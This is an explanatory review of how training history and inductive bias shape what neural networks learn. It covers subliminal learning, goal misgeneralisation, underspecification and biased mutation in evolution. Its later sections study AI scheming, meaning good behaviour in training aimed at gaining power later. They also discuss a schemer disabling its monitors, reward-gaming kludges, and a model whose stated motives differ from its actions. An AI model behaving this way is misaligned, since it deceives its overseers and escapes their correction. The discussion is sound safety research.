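Starting weights can also affect what one model learns from another. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire traits from outputs that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, has it continue lists of numbers, and discards any response that contains anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining responses sometimes becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The training loss scores no answers about animals, so the preference is a by-product of imitating the numbers.

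Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this must happen under certain conditions. The teacher and student must start from the same weights, and the teacher must have taken a single small gradient step, Δ_T, on its own loss. Let *J* describe how the outputs on some unrelated input change with each weight. The teacher's outputs on that input have then changed by about *J*Δ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher, that step is

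Δ_S = *c* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T, where *c* is positive

Multiplying the two steps together gives

Δ_T·Δ_S = *c*|*J*Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction. The teacher's step followed the downward slope of its own loss, so the student's small step cannot raise that loss, whatever the unrelated input was.

Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have two weights, *a* and *b*. Each network's task output is *a*, and its unrelated output is *a* + *b*. The teacher starts with both weights at 0. Training raises its *a* to 1 and leaves *b* alone, so its unrelated output also rises to 1. If the student also starts with both weights at 0 and learns to match only the teacher's unrelated output, both of its weights rise to 0.5, which moves its task output halfway to the teacher's. But if the student starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = −3, its unrelated output has to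 rise from −1 to 1. Both weights rise by 1, so *a* reaches 3 and the student's task output moves further from the teacher's.

The proof covers only one training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect continues over a full training run. The teacher and student networks each had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. When the two networks shared starting weights, the student classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for random guessing.

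The student's training steps were nearly at right angles to the steps that would have improved its digit classification, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the two pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps, and these small effects added up. Removing the shared part from each step reduced accuracy to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the shared part caused the student to learn to classify digits.

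Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that more of what the teacher has learned can reach the student in this experiment when there are more extra outputs. They also explain that random noise works better than real images because it activates more of the network.

### Whether the models must share their starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that nothing would lead such models to develop the same links between numbers and animals, so transfer requires shared starting weights. But more recently, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small language models and found transfer, though weaker, even when the starting weights differed.

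The table gives the percentage of students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. It also gives the median increase among those students, in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the training text for the Pythia models and the choice of text for the OLMo models.

| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia students | Pythia increase | OLMo students | OLMo increase |
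|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was much stronger when both models came from the same base model. Sharing only the starting weights also helped for Pythia, but made no clear difference for OLMo. Tang and colleagues had to train two of the Pythia models themselves, because the published models that were meant to differ only in their starting weights all started from the same weights.

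These results don't contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer but doesn't rule out other routes. The frequencies of the numbers may be one such route. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models remained, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo. If two models learned similar associations between numbers and animals from similar text, these frequencies could carry a preference from one to the other.

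It is also unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it in a Qwen model when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the input. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained student. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. However, their strongest results between different Pythia models often came from long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

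In language models, the trait may pass from teacher to student as a single direction in the model's internal values. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing this direction from the student's internal values eliminated nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out, however, that when the teacher loves owls, the experiment can't distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that has only become more likely to mention owls. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) used each student as the next teacher and found that a trait that reached the first student weakened slowly but did not disappear.

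### Habits that fade without opposition

The false belief that salmon can fly disappeared because the loss penalised it. But an ability can also fade when it gives the right answer every time. In-context learning is a model's ability to use examples in the input to do a task without changing its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can appear during training and then vanish.

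Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled drawings of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth drawing to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label from a matching drawing or retrieve it from its weights.

Singh and colleagues tested for copying with two characters, randomly labelling one 0 and the other 1. Recall doesn't help here, so a network that can't copy should be right half the time. Accuracy rose well above 50% and later fell back towards it, while the training loss continued to fall. An earlier study of the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, too soon to see this, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

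Even after the network answers every training example correctly, the loss can keep falling as the network becomes more confident. Recall could therefore gradually displace copying, even if its long-run advantage is small. Making the network deeper did not consistently prevent copying from fading. Copying faded more slowly when there were more characters to remember, and L2 regularisation seemed to stop the fading. Each experiment used only two seeds, but copying also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with token vectors from LLaMA language models.

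*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the idea of a long-run advantage. It describes the two strategies as both competing and cooperating during training. Networks learn in-context copying faster, but training eventually favours a strategy that relies more on the weights. The researchers removed this advantage with a modest change to the data. They made sure the examples included the exact drawing that the network had to label, and copying lasted.

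### What later training leaves of pretraining

After pretraining a language model, developers usually align it, which means training it further to make it helpful and safe. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment is fragile because models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a property it calls elasticity.

The paper treats prediction as compression. A model that gives a text probability *p* can store it in about −log₂ *p* bits, so texts it predicts better take fewer bits to store. According to the paper, when further training disturbs a model, its compression of each earlier data set changes in inverse proportion to the size of that data set. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data would change about 1,000 times as much as compression of the pretraining data. In the experiments, elasticity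 increased with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data.

The effect of data set size is hard to isolate, though, because pretraining also comes first, lasts longer and covers far more subjects than alignment. The theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, described in the paper as its main theoretical limitation, and cost prevented a systematic test across the whole of pretraining and alignment. A model that loses an aligned behaviour could also adopt some third behaviour instead of returning to the pretrained one.

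Some pretrained habits also give way easily, as Qwen2.5-7B's habit of writing code did when correct answers earned reward. A general tendency to resist alignment therefore isn't enough to predict what will happen to a particular habit, because the outcome also depends on the reward for that habit and its alternatives.

Comparing different versions of pretraining, as Mao and colleagues did with their two OLMo snapshots, gives more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues took snapshots of Pythia models throughout pretraining and tried to pass a preference for an animal from one snapshot to another. In one version of the experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Students with only 2,000 steps of pretraining acquired almost none of the preference from teachers with much more, but the more trained models did acquire it when the 2,000-step models were the teachers.

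More pretraining thus made these models learn a new preference more readily, although some still learned it better than others. This is compatible with elasticity, since a model could acquire a preference easily and lose it just as easily under further training. To test that, researchers would have to give models with different pretraining the same preference, then train them all on the same unrelated text and measure how much of the preference remained.

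### Conditions for each outcome

A habit is most likely to last if it forms before the outcome of training has settled and later training does not push against it. If the loss does not depend on a weight, ordinary gradient descent leaves it unchanged. L2 regularisation shrinks it, multiplying it by (1 − 2ηλ)^*t* over *t* steps. If 2ηλ = 0.0001, for example, the weight falls to 37% of its value after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000.

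L2 regularisation helped in-context copying to last. This kind of regularisation can remove a habit that nothing supports, but it can also stop a competing solution from taking over, perhaps because that solution needs larger weights. An early behaviour is most likely to fade when a slower-to-learn solution also works and has a slight long-run advantage, and training continues long enough for that advantage to matter.

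An early behaviour is overwritten only if data or rewards favour a different one and the network can still learn from them. Nikishin and colleagues' agent with rare rewards met the first condition, but could not learn a different behaviour until the researchers reset part of its network. Timing also matters, because clear photographs reversed the effects of training on blurred ones only if they were introduced early enough.

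## What decides behaviour when reward cannot tell two policies apart

Later training can overwrite a behaviour only if some data or reward favours a different one, and sometimes nothing does. Two policies that take the same actions throughout training earn the same reward, but they may act very differently in situations that training never included. Which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias and training history.

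### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created this situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Agents trained from other random seeds did the same.

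Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what earned the reward. To distinguish this from an agent that loses its skills, they compare the probability of the agent's path τ under two assumptions. The first probability, *p*_agt(τ), assumes the agent is pursuing some goal and is averaged over the possible goals. The second, *p*_dev(τ), assumes the agent is following some policy with no goal behind it. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and, on average, *p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

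The word "goal" may overstate what the CoinRun agent learned. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) compared a standard agent with a program that cycled randomly through moves to the right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and learning to avoid monsters and lava could explain the difference.

The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest value to the position just before it. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

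In one experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape even though pursuing either would have earned the same reward in training.

An agent can learn a substitute goal even if it matches the reward imperfectly. One agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. It is harder to predict which substitute an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approaches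 this by training agents to seek one object, or two in succession, and then measuring which they choose when offered a pair.

### How much variety is enough

CoinRun agents became much better at going to the coin when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was always in a region near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make that region quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

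Including a few training levels where the coin is out of place is not guaranteed to teach the agent to seek it. If these make up 2% of levels and the coin is worth 10 points, an agent that misses it on all of them loses only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per level on average. Training that gets within 0.2 points of the best possible average could therefore still produce an agent that runs past the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this result. It proposes training the agent to minimise its worst-case regret instead of its average regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the coin has a regret of up to 10 on the levels it gets wrong, however rare they are.

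### Equal test scores, different models

Networks trained without reward have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model had to use it to get the best score, and copies trained from different seeds should all share the fault. In an underspecified problem, a model that relied on the right features would score just as well, but the usual tests can't distinguish it from models that don't, so copies should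 have different faults.

D'Amour and colleagues varied arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, and gave the resulting models stress tests, which check how a model behaves on specially chosen inputs. In every application they studied, including medical imaging and predictions from health records, models with nearly identical scores on ordinary tests differed in how well they handled altered data or served different groups of people. The 100 copies of BERT similarly differed on sentences for which their training had not determined an answer.

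Varying the seed does not always reveal the problem, though. The CoinRun agents behaved alike even though their rewards had not determined what they should do. They shared an architecture and a training algorithm, and the bias from these presumably outweighed the influence of the seed.

### What ten bits of simplicity are worth

Simplicity is one candidate for such a bias. Suppose two rules fit the training data equally well, but the shortest description of one is 20 bits long and that of the other is 30 bits. Under the simplicity bound with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, random weights produce the simpler rule with probability at most 2^−20 and the more complex rule with probability at most 2^−30. The first limit is 2^10 = 1,024 times the second.

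The bound gives only a maximum probability for each rule, so the simpler rule need not be 1,024 times more likely. If the simpler rule had a probability of 2^−32, well below its limit, and the complex rule reached its limit of 2^−30, the complex rule would be four times more likely. The factor of 1,024 also depends on *a*, and would be only 32 if *a* were 0.5. The 10-bit difference depends on the language used to write the descriptions. The bound also applies to random weights, whereas gradient descent may reach one rule more easily than the other.

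The number of alternatives matters too. Suppose 1,024 different rules fit the data, each 10 bits longer than the simple one, and every rule is as probable as its limit allows. Together they are exactly as likely as the simple rule. With a million such rules, the network would almost certainly compute a complex one, although the simple rule would still be the most likely single rule. Predicting what kind of rule a network will learn therefore requires both the probability of each rule and the number of rules of each kind.

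### Counting the aims an AI could have

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether an AI might perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. Suppose an AI understands that it is in training and has a long-term aim, such as proving as many theorems as possible over the next century. Behaving well now could help it keep that aim and act on it after training. Almost any other long-term aim would give it the same reason to behave well, whereas an AI that does not scheme needs a fairly specific aim to earn high reward. According to the counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer, other things being equal, because many more aims lead to scheming.

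Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. He admits it is "not especially principled". He estimates the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat above human level and trained with standard methods on long, real-world tasks.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from all those that get the 992 training problems right would answer a new problem correctly about once in 19,999 tries. Real networks do far better. Networks can also represent functions that fail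 to generalise, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random straight line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer depends on what one picks at random: 1/3 for the line's two ends, 1/2 for its distance from the centre, and 1/4 for its midpoint. A list of an AI's possible aims similarly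 depends on how one describes them.

### Replies to the objection

A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay replies that one should count networks rather than functions. Because of simplicity bias, this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Counting networks therefore avoids the absurd conclusion about addition, but it doesn't restore the original argument. Someone would still have to show that schemers occupy more of the weight space than other models that earn high reward, and nobody knows how to measure that for an advanced AI.

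Another reader argues that schemers might do well on such a measure, because "pursue some goal", with the goal left to chance, takes less space to write down than "pursue this particular helpful goal". The reader grants that deception needs extra computation, which would count against schemers if training favours fast computation. It is uncertain how strongly training favours speed in large models.

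Carlsmith replies that the success of ordinary training shows only that gradient descent has some useful bias. An argument against scheming would also have to identify that bias and show that it works against schemers. A schemer isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because it pursues the same aim during training and afterwards.

Belrose and Pope suggest some biases that would count against scheming. One is spectral bias, the tendency towards smooth functions, since a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it could succeed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experiments measured smoothness in inputs such as pixel values, and a change that is abrupt in the input can be gradual in a network's internal representation. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of reasoning.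 But a language model that writes out its reasoning can carry a chain across many steps of text.

Inductive bias could also make matters worse. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a learner that favours simple solutions might learn a crude substitute even if the data fully specify the right behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates this route to harmful long-term goals anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's biases and how people use it.

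If a schemer and an honest AI behave identically in training, reward can't favour honesty, and only the learner's biases could. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares the situation to evolution. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would build something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common because the process that produced animals favoured them. Natural selection, unlike reward in this case, could favour legs because they helped animals to survive.

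Some of the disagreement is about whether an AI has a definite aim at all. Belrose and Pope take up Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They think there is no precise answer beyond how the frog behaves, and that evolution and gradient descent only need to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. CoinRun shows that the practical problem remains, because once the coin moves, "go right" and "go to the coin" lead to different places, whether or not either was ever a goal inside the agent. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns take over in unfamiliar situations.

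Both sides can also draw on the finding that adding a few levels with randomly placed coins was enough to correct the agent. A critic of the counting argument notes that astronomically many strange policies would have fitted those levels too, yet the agent learned to go to the coin. A defender replies that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme. A schemer would collect the coin in the added levels too, so they would not distinguish it from an honest agent.

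### Selection and starting probability

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model separates how strongly training favours a motive from how likely that motive was to begin with. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several motives that training might favour equally. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence as a means to some other long-term aim. A kludge has a collection of smaller aims that happened to lead to reward, such as flattering the user or writing code that only passes the tests.

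All of these would exploit a faulty test during training, so seeing an AI do so doesn't reveal its motive. After training they could behave very differently. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge probably wouldn't carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently.

Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two motives' shares of a model's responses changes only if their rewards differ. Suppose motive A produces 2% of responses and motive B produces 1%. Both always earn a reward of 1, and the other 97% of responses earn 0. As the unrewarded responses disappear, the ratio of A to B stays at two to one, so A approaches 67% and B 33%.

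With the ordinary gradient, the score of each motive grows at the rate π_*i*(*r*_*i* − *r̄*), so

d(θ_A − θ_B)/d*t* = (π_A − π_B)(1 − *r̄*)

The right-hand side is positive whenever A is more common than B, so A's lead keeps growing. The difference *e*^(−θ_A) − *e*^(−θ_B) stays constant, so we can calculate the result. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, A produces about 97% of responses and B about 2%. A and B earned the same reward, but training turned A's small initial lead into almost complete dominance. In a real network the two motives would share weights, so rewarding a response could strengthen both, and the outcome might be less extreme.

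The follow-up essay lists some things that the behavioural selection model leaves out. An AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could matter more than anything else. Its motives could also change after training, especially if AIs gain better memory and more ways to communicate with one another.

### Choosing a motive for a language model

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested whether earlier training can determine which of two motives a language model acquires. The researchers used midtraining, an extra stage in which a pretrained model reads many documents on a chosen subject. In this case, the documents described dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes. One model read about dispatchers who maximised profit, and the other read about dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules. Both models were then trained on the same kind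 of examples, 8,192 decisions in which the most profitable choice was also the one the charter required.

On new decisions where the two motives conflicted, the model given documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model given documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The examples fitted both motives equally well, so this difference must have come from the earlier documents.

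A few unambiguous examples were enough to outweigh this influence, as in CoinRun. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that clearly favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The first model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its motives may not reveal which one guides its actions.

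The training method also mattered. In a different model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when the researchers taught the ambiguous task with examples, but by only 8% when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models trained the second way mostly chose profit, whatever they had read. When the model could reason in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose profit. Comparing prices may be an easier rule to find by trial and error than checking a charter, though the experiment doesn't test this.

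Describing a rule was also much less effective than demonstrating it. When the later examples clearly favoured the charter but illustrated only five of its seven rules, models learned those five almost perfectly. Reading about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Researchers planted these motives on purpose, so the results show that training history can settle an ambiguity, but not which motives ordinary training tends to produce.

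### Evidence that would move each side

Evidence of a strong bias towards harmless motives should reassure someone who accepts the counting argument, but more good behaviour in training should not, because a schemer would behave well too. To look for such a bias, researchers could train many models from different seeds on tasks that models with different motives would do equally well, then test them where those motives lead to different actions. If nearly all the models had the same harmless motive, the number of other possible motives would matter much less. The models would need to be capable of scheming, and researchers would need to use tests the models could not recognise or read the motives from the models' internals.

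Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. If that were the rate per trained model, 30 independent runs would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one schemer, so a single clear case that nobody had deliberately induced would be strong evidence against their estimate. If the rate were 25%, as Carlsmith's estimate might suggest, the chance of seeing no schemer in 30 runs would be about 0.02%. Real runs are not fully independent because they share architectures and data, so either result would be somewhat weaker evidence than these figures imply.

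The aims of any schemers would also be evidence of why they arose. If they arose because so many aims lead to scheming, different training runs should produce schemers with different aims. If the same aim kept appearing, that would suggest an inductive bias towards it.

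## Why blind mutation still favours some traits

Counting arguments go wrong when they assume that every possibility is equally likely. People sometimes make the same assumption about mutation because biologists call it random, which can mean either undirected or uniform. The standard view in biology is that mutation is undirected, meaning that it occurs without regard to what an organism needs. A drought, for example, does not make mutations for drought resistance any more likely. But mutation is not uniform, because it produces some traits with a higher probability than others. A loaded die is also undirected without being uniform, since it favours some numbers regardless of which one the player needs.

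Uniformly random mutations don't make all traits equally likely, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, write of "random (uniformly distributed) mutations". Even if every letter of DNA were equally likely to change into every other letter, some traits would still appear far more often than others, because far more sequences produce them.

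### From sequences to traits

An organism's genotype is its genetic sequence, and its phenotype is the trait, or set of traits, that the sequence produces. The genotype-phenotype map takes each sequence to its trait. If *N*_*p* of the *N*_*G* possible sequences produce trait *p*, the frequency of that trait is

*F*_*p* = *N*_*p* / *N*_*G*

Suppose a sequence has 20 letters from an alphabet of four, as in DNA. One trait requires particular letters at five positions and another requires them at ten, and the remaining letters make no difference. Then 4^15 sequences (about one in a thousand) produce the first trait, and 4^10 (about one in a million) produce the second.

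Real maps are less tidy than the example, but most are similarly imbalanced. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) lists among the properties shared by most known maps that a few traits have very many sequences each, while most have few. As in the example, this may be because some positions do not affect the trait.

The best-studied map from genotype to trait is that of RNA, a chain of four kinds of bases that folds when some of its bases pair. The genotype is the order of the bases, and the trait is the pattern of pairs, which software can predict from the sequence. The roughly 1.1 × 10^12 RNA sequences of length 20 fold into only 11,219 structures, and most of the sequences fold into a small minority of these.

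### How long a trait takes to appear

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated how this imbalance affects evolution. Take a population of *N* individuals that all have trait *q*. Each individual has *L* letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ per generation, so about *NL*μ mutations occur in the whole population every generation. Let φ_*pq* be the probability that one mutation changes trait *q* into trait *p*, averaged over all the sequences that produce *q*. The expected number of new individuals with trait *p* in each generation is then

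*m* = *NL*μφ_*pq*

If these individuals appear independently of one another, the probability that none appears in one generation is *e*^(−*m*), and the probability that none appears in *T* generations is *e*^(−*mT*). The median discovery time *T*_*p* is the time at which this probability reaches one half:

*T*_*p* = ln 2 / (*NL*μφ_*pq*)

For example, if *N* = 100,000, *L* = 20 and μ = 10^−5, there are 20 mutations per generation. A trait with φ = 10^−3 then takes about 35 generations to appear, while one with φ = 10^−8 takes about 3.5 million.

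The formula requires *L*μ to be much less than 1, so that double mutations are rare enough to ignore, and *NL*μ to be much greater than 1, so that the population is spread over many different sequences. It also assumes that nobody has trait *p* at the start and that the population keeps trait *q* in the meantime.

When *NL*μ is much less than 1, nearly all the individuals have the same sequence, and extra individuals mostly repeat the same few mutations. To find anything new, the population has to drift to other sequences that also produce *q*. If *N* is much larger than *L*, the population size then drops out of the formula:

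*T*_*p* = ln 2 / (3*L*²μρφ_*pq*)

Here ρ is the fraction of mutations that leave the trait unchanged, and 3 is the number of other letters each letter can change into. Under both formulas, a trait that is 100,000 times less likely to arise takes 100,000 times as long to appear.

The probability φ_*pq* depends on the population's starting trait. For RNA, it is roughly proportional to *F*_*p*, but with a lot of scatter, and it is zero for some common structures.

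Schaper and Louis tested the theory by simulating 100 RNA molecules of length 20 for 2 billion generations, with μ = 10^−5. The molecules started with the third most common structure, from which single mutations could reach over 8,600 others. The most common of these typically appeared within about 1,000 generations, but 3,705 of the reachable structures, or 43%, had not appeared by the end. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than 10^13 generations.

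Discovery was slower than either formula predicts because RNA sequences that differ by one letter tend to have similar mutants, so a short drift produces little that is new. The first formula predicted the discovery times well only after *N* was multiplied by 0.07, a factor chosen to fit the results. Even then, the times for structures with nearly the same φ could differ about tenfold.

The figure of 3,705 is due in large part to the small population. With 100 molecules, *NL*μ is only 0.02. With a million, it would be 200, and by the first formula the population should find nearly all the missing structures in the same 2 billion generations, though the order in which structures tend to appear would be much the same.

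### When a common trait beats a fitter one

The order in which traits appear matters because a population can settle on one trait before a better one arises. Selection can't spread a trait that no member of the population has, just as in the replicator equation a trait with a share of zero stays at zero.

Schaper and Louis simulated this with 1,000 RNA molecules of length 12 and two structures that were both fitter than the original. A mutation produced the common structure with probability 0.067 and the rare one with probability 0.0015, about 45 times less often. No single mutation could turn one into the other, so a population that settled on either would be unlikely to leave it. The common structure was 0.2% fitter than the original, and the researchers varied the fitness of the rare one. The common structure was much more likely to spread to the whole population, even when the rare structure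 was much fitter.

This effect is called the arrival of the frequent. The name plays on a remark by Hugo de Vries, an early advocate of mutation's role in evolution, that natural selection can explain the survival of the fittest but not their arrival.

Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, give a formula for how much extra fitness a rare trait needs. Suppose that new mutants appear independently at a steady rate. A single mutant with a small advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of taking over a large population, since most new mutants die out by chance. Each trait therefore becomes fixed at a rate proportional to *s*φ, and the probability that the rare trait *r* does so before the frequent trait *f* is

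*s*_*r*φ_*r* / (*s*_*r*φ_*r* + *s*_*f*φ_*f*)

If the frequent trait arises 45 times as often and the rare one has ten times the advantage, the rare trait wins with probability 10/(10 + 45), or about 18%. It would need 45 times the advantage for an even chance.

This formula still gives selection too much influence when mutations are rare, because mutants do not then appear at a steady rate. The population stays on one sequence for a long time. If a single mutation of that sequence can produce the new trait, the trait appears again and again, and if not, it doesn't appear at all. Martin and colleagues calculate that each such burst contains about

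*M* = *N* / (3*L*ρ)

mutants, and that the trait becomes fixed during the burst with probability *PM*/(1 + *PM*), where *P* is the chance for a single mutant. In one of their simulations *M* was about 78. With an advantage of 5%, a single mutant has about a 10% chance of taking over, but a burst of 78 has an 88% chance. Doubling the advantage nearly doubles the chance for the single mutant and raises the chance for the burst only to 93%. Once a burst is almost certain to succeed, what matters is which trait has the first burst, and fitness has no effect on that.

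Their simulations of RNA confirmed this. Raising the advantage of a new structure about a hundredfold cut its average time to fixation by a factor of only 2.6, compared with a factor of 62 when mutants appeared at a steady rate. In another contest, between a common structure and a rare one, extra fitness also helped the rare structure much less than the steady-rate formula predicts. The bursts were weaker at high mutation rates, where the population spreads over many sequences.

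At high mutation rates, common traits have another advantage, which biologists call the survival of the flattest. They tend to be more robust, so further mutation removes them from fewer offspring. This helps a trait only after it has appeared, whereas the arrival of the frequent can keep a rival trait from appearing at all.

Rare traits are even less likely to evolve when the environment changes. In the example with 20 mutations per generation, suppose a trait with φ = 10^−8 would be useful for 10,000 generations before conditions change. The probability that it appears even once in that time is about 0.2%.

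### Evidence from proteins and RNA

These simulations show what biased variation can do. To test whether it has affected real organisms, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, began with protein complexes, which are protein units that stick together. A ring of six identical units can use the same joint six times, whereas an irregular cluster needs several kinds of joint, and each has to evolve. More sequences should therefore produce the ring. In a collection of 34,287 complexes, those with six units were far more symmetric than the full range of possible six-unit clusters, and the most common ones needed few kinds of joint.

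Natural selection could also have produced this pattern if symmetric complexes work better. Johnston and colleagues therefore simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together according to rules in a genome. Every 16-tile shape had the same fitness, so selection favoured that size but not symmetry. Of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, but these made up about 30% of the shapes that became fixed, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. How often each shape evolved also closely matched how often randomly drawn genomes produced it.

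This is strong evidence that biased variation can produce symmetry without selection. Johnston and colleagues go further and conclude that biased variation is the main reason for symmetry in real protein complexes. That is plausible, but the tile model can't rule out that selection also favoured symmetry in proteins, since both would make symmetry more common.

RNA allows a direct comparison between nature and random sampling. About 3 million structures are possible for RNA of length 30, but a database of functional natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. How often a structure appeared in the database correlated at 0.71 with how often random sequences folded into it. For the broad outlines of structures in RNA of length 100, the correlation was 0.92. Random sequences have no history of selection, so the most natural explanation for such close agreement is that the map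 from sequence to structure favours some structures. Srivastava and colleagues, discussing similar results, add that common structures may also be fit enough, because small differences in structure may not matter much to what the molecule does.

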